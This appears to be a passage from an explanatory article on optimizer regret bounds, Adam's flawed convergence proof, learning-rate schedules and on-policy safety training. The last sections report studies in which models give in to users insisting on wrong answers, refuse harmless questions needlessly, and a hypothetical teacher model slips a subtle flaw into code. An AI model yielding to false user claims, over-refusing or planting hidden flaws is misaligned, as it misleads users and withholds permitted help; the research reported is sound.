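The best γ is D divided by the square root of this sum, but nobody knows the sum in advance. AdaGrad, which Duchi, Hazan and Singer derived from a regret bound in 2011, uses the sum so far instead, and keeps a separate sum for each weight. If one weight has had a slope of 1 for 10,000 rounds and another for only 100, AdaGrad moves the second ten times as far for the same slope.

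Adam, which Kingma and Ba published in 2015, replaces AdaGrad's sum of squared slopes with a moving average that gives recent slopes more weight. Kingma and Ba also published a proof that Adam's average regret goes to zero, but Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed with a counterexample in 2018 that the proof is wrong. Their paper, *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, traces the main error to the assumption that the factor multiplying each slope never increases. This is true of AdaGrad, because a sum of squares can't fall, but Adam's moving average falls once a steep slope is far enough in the past, and the factor can then grow.

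A simple case based on *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) shows the consequence. A weight x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The loss is 3x in one round and −x in each of the next two, and the cycle repeats forever. The three losses add up to x, so the best fixed value is −1. In the extreme case, Adam uses only the latest slope and divides it by its own size. This leaves only the slope's sign, so all steps have nearly the same length. In each cycle Adam moves x one step to the left and two to the right, so x ends up near 1, the worst possible value. From then on the regret grows by about 2 per cycle.

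Heilman and Mohanty prove that a version of this example works for every fixed choice of Adam's two memory settings, and also for the popular variants AdamW and Muon. The 2018 theorem already covered the settings used for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. But with GPT-3's settings, the regret in the three-round example is tiny, at most 0.002 per round. By Heilman and Mohanty's formulas, this is because x drifts the wrong way only if the steep slope is below about 2.0027. They also cite work showing that, for a given problem, some settings do make Adam converge.

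Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix for Adam called AMSGrad, which uses the largest moving average so far. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) corrected an error in AMSGrad's proof as well. AMSGrad has a valid regret bound of order √T, but Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam still seems to be more widely used.

### Learning-rate schedules

The *learning rate* scales all of an optimizer's steps, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. They have found good schedules mostly by trial and error. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares the loss curves of language models with a bound for gradient descent on convex losses. The two had nearly the same shape, including a sudden drop when the learning rate began its final decline.

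Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to plan longer runs for models with 124 and 210 million parameters. According to the bound, a run extended to twice its planned length should continue at 52.5% of the original learning rate, and one extended to four times its planned length at 37.5%. This lowered the loss by about 0.01, which would otherwise have taken 6% to 7% more training. The theorem doesn't apply to these models, because they were trained with AdamW and their losses aren't convex. Schaipp and colleagues say they have no explanation for why it fits the models so well.

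*ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) relies on regret more directly. The method keeps a running average of the weights and uses it as the finished model. For convex losses, this model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most the optimizer's average regret, with some rounds counting more than others. If regret grows like √T over T rounds, the bound on this gap shrinks like 1/√T.

Real loss curves followed this pattern closely. For a model with 500 million parameters, a curve fitted to an early tenth of the run predicted nearly all the rest. In a long run, a model with 120 million parameters reached the same loss as with a standard schedule in 31% less training time. In short runs, the method did not improve the final loss. It also needed fixes found through experiments, because an earlier version had failed when each step used a large batch of text.

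### Safer or only more capable

Developers could adopt these methods without a valid guarantee because an ordinary experiment shows whether test scores rise or the loss falls. They needed the theory only as a source of ideas worth trying. Experiments can't replace a guarantee against rare disasters in the same way, because practical tests are too small to detect such disasters.

The studies of learning-rate schedules measured only loss. Cheaper training helps a developer build either a better safety filter or a more dangerous model, so these results don't show that any model became safer.

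There is direct evidence that on-policy training can improve safety. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the same model as student and teacher. The student answered multiple-choice questions in which the user insisted on a wrong answer, and the teacher scored each token of the student's reply as if the user had not done so. Across three models, the student chose the user's wrong answer on 8.1% of new questions, compared with 15.4% before training and 11.2% after training on fixed replies from the teacher.

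The on-policy version also did less damage to other abilities. Training one model on fixed replies lowered its scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 percentage points, while on-policy training lowered them by about 7 at most. In another test, the teacher saw a safety fact that the student didn't, such as that children under two shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes. In two of three models, on-policy students then raised relevant dangers in unfamiliar subjects more often than the other students did. One model also became more reluctant to answer harmless questions.

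Two further studies had similar results. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that on-policy self-distillation led to less harmful output, fewer needless refusals and better reasoning than comparable training on fixed text. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), student models learned from a teacher whose pretraining had emphasized safety. Further training on school mathematics made all the students more vulnerable to attacks, but the on-policy students less so.

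These experiments measured average rates on test prompts, which can reveal improvements of a few percentage points. Han and colleagues add that their method works only if the teacher behaves well when given the right prompt. A teacher that inserts the same subtle flaw into its code regardless of the prompt would reward the student for inserting it too.
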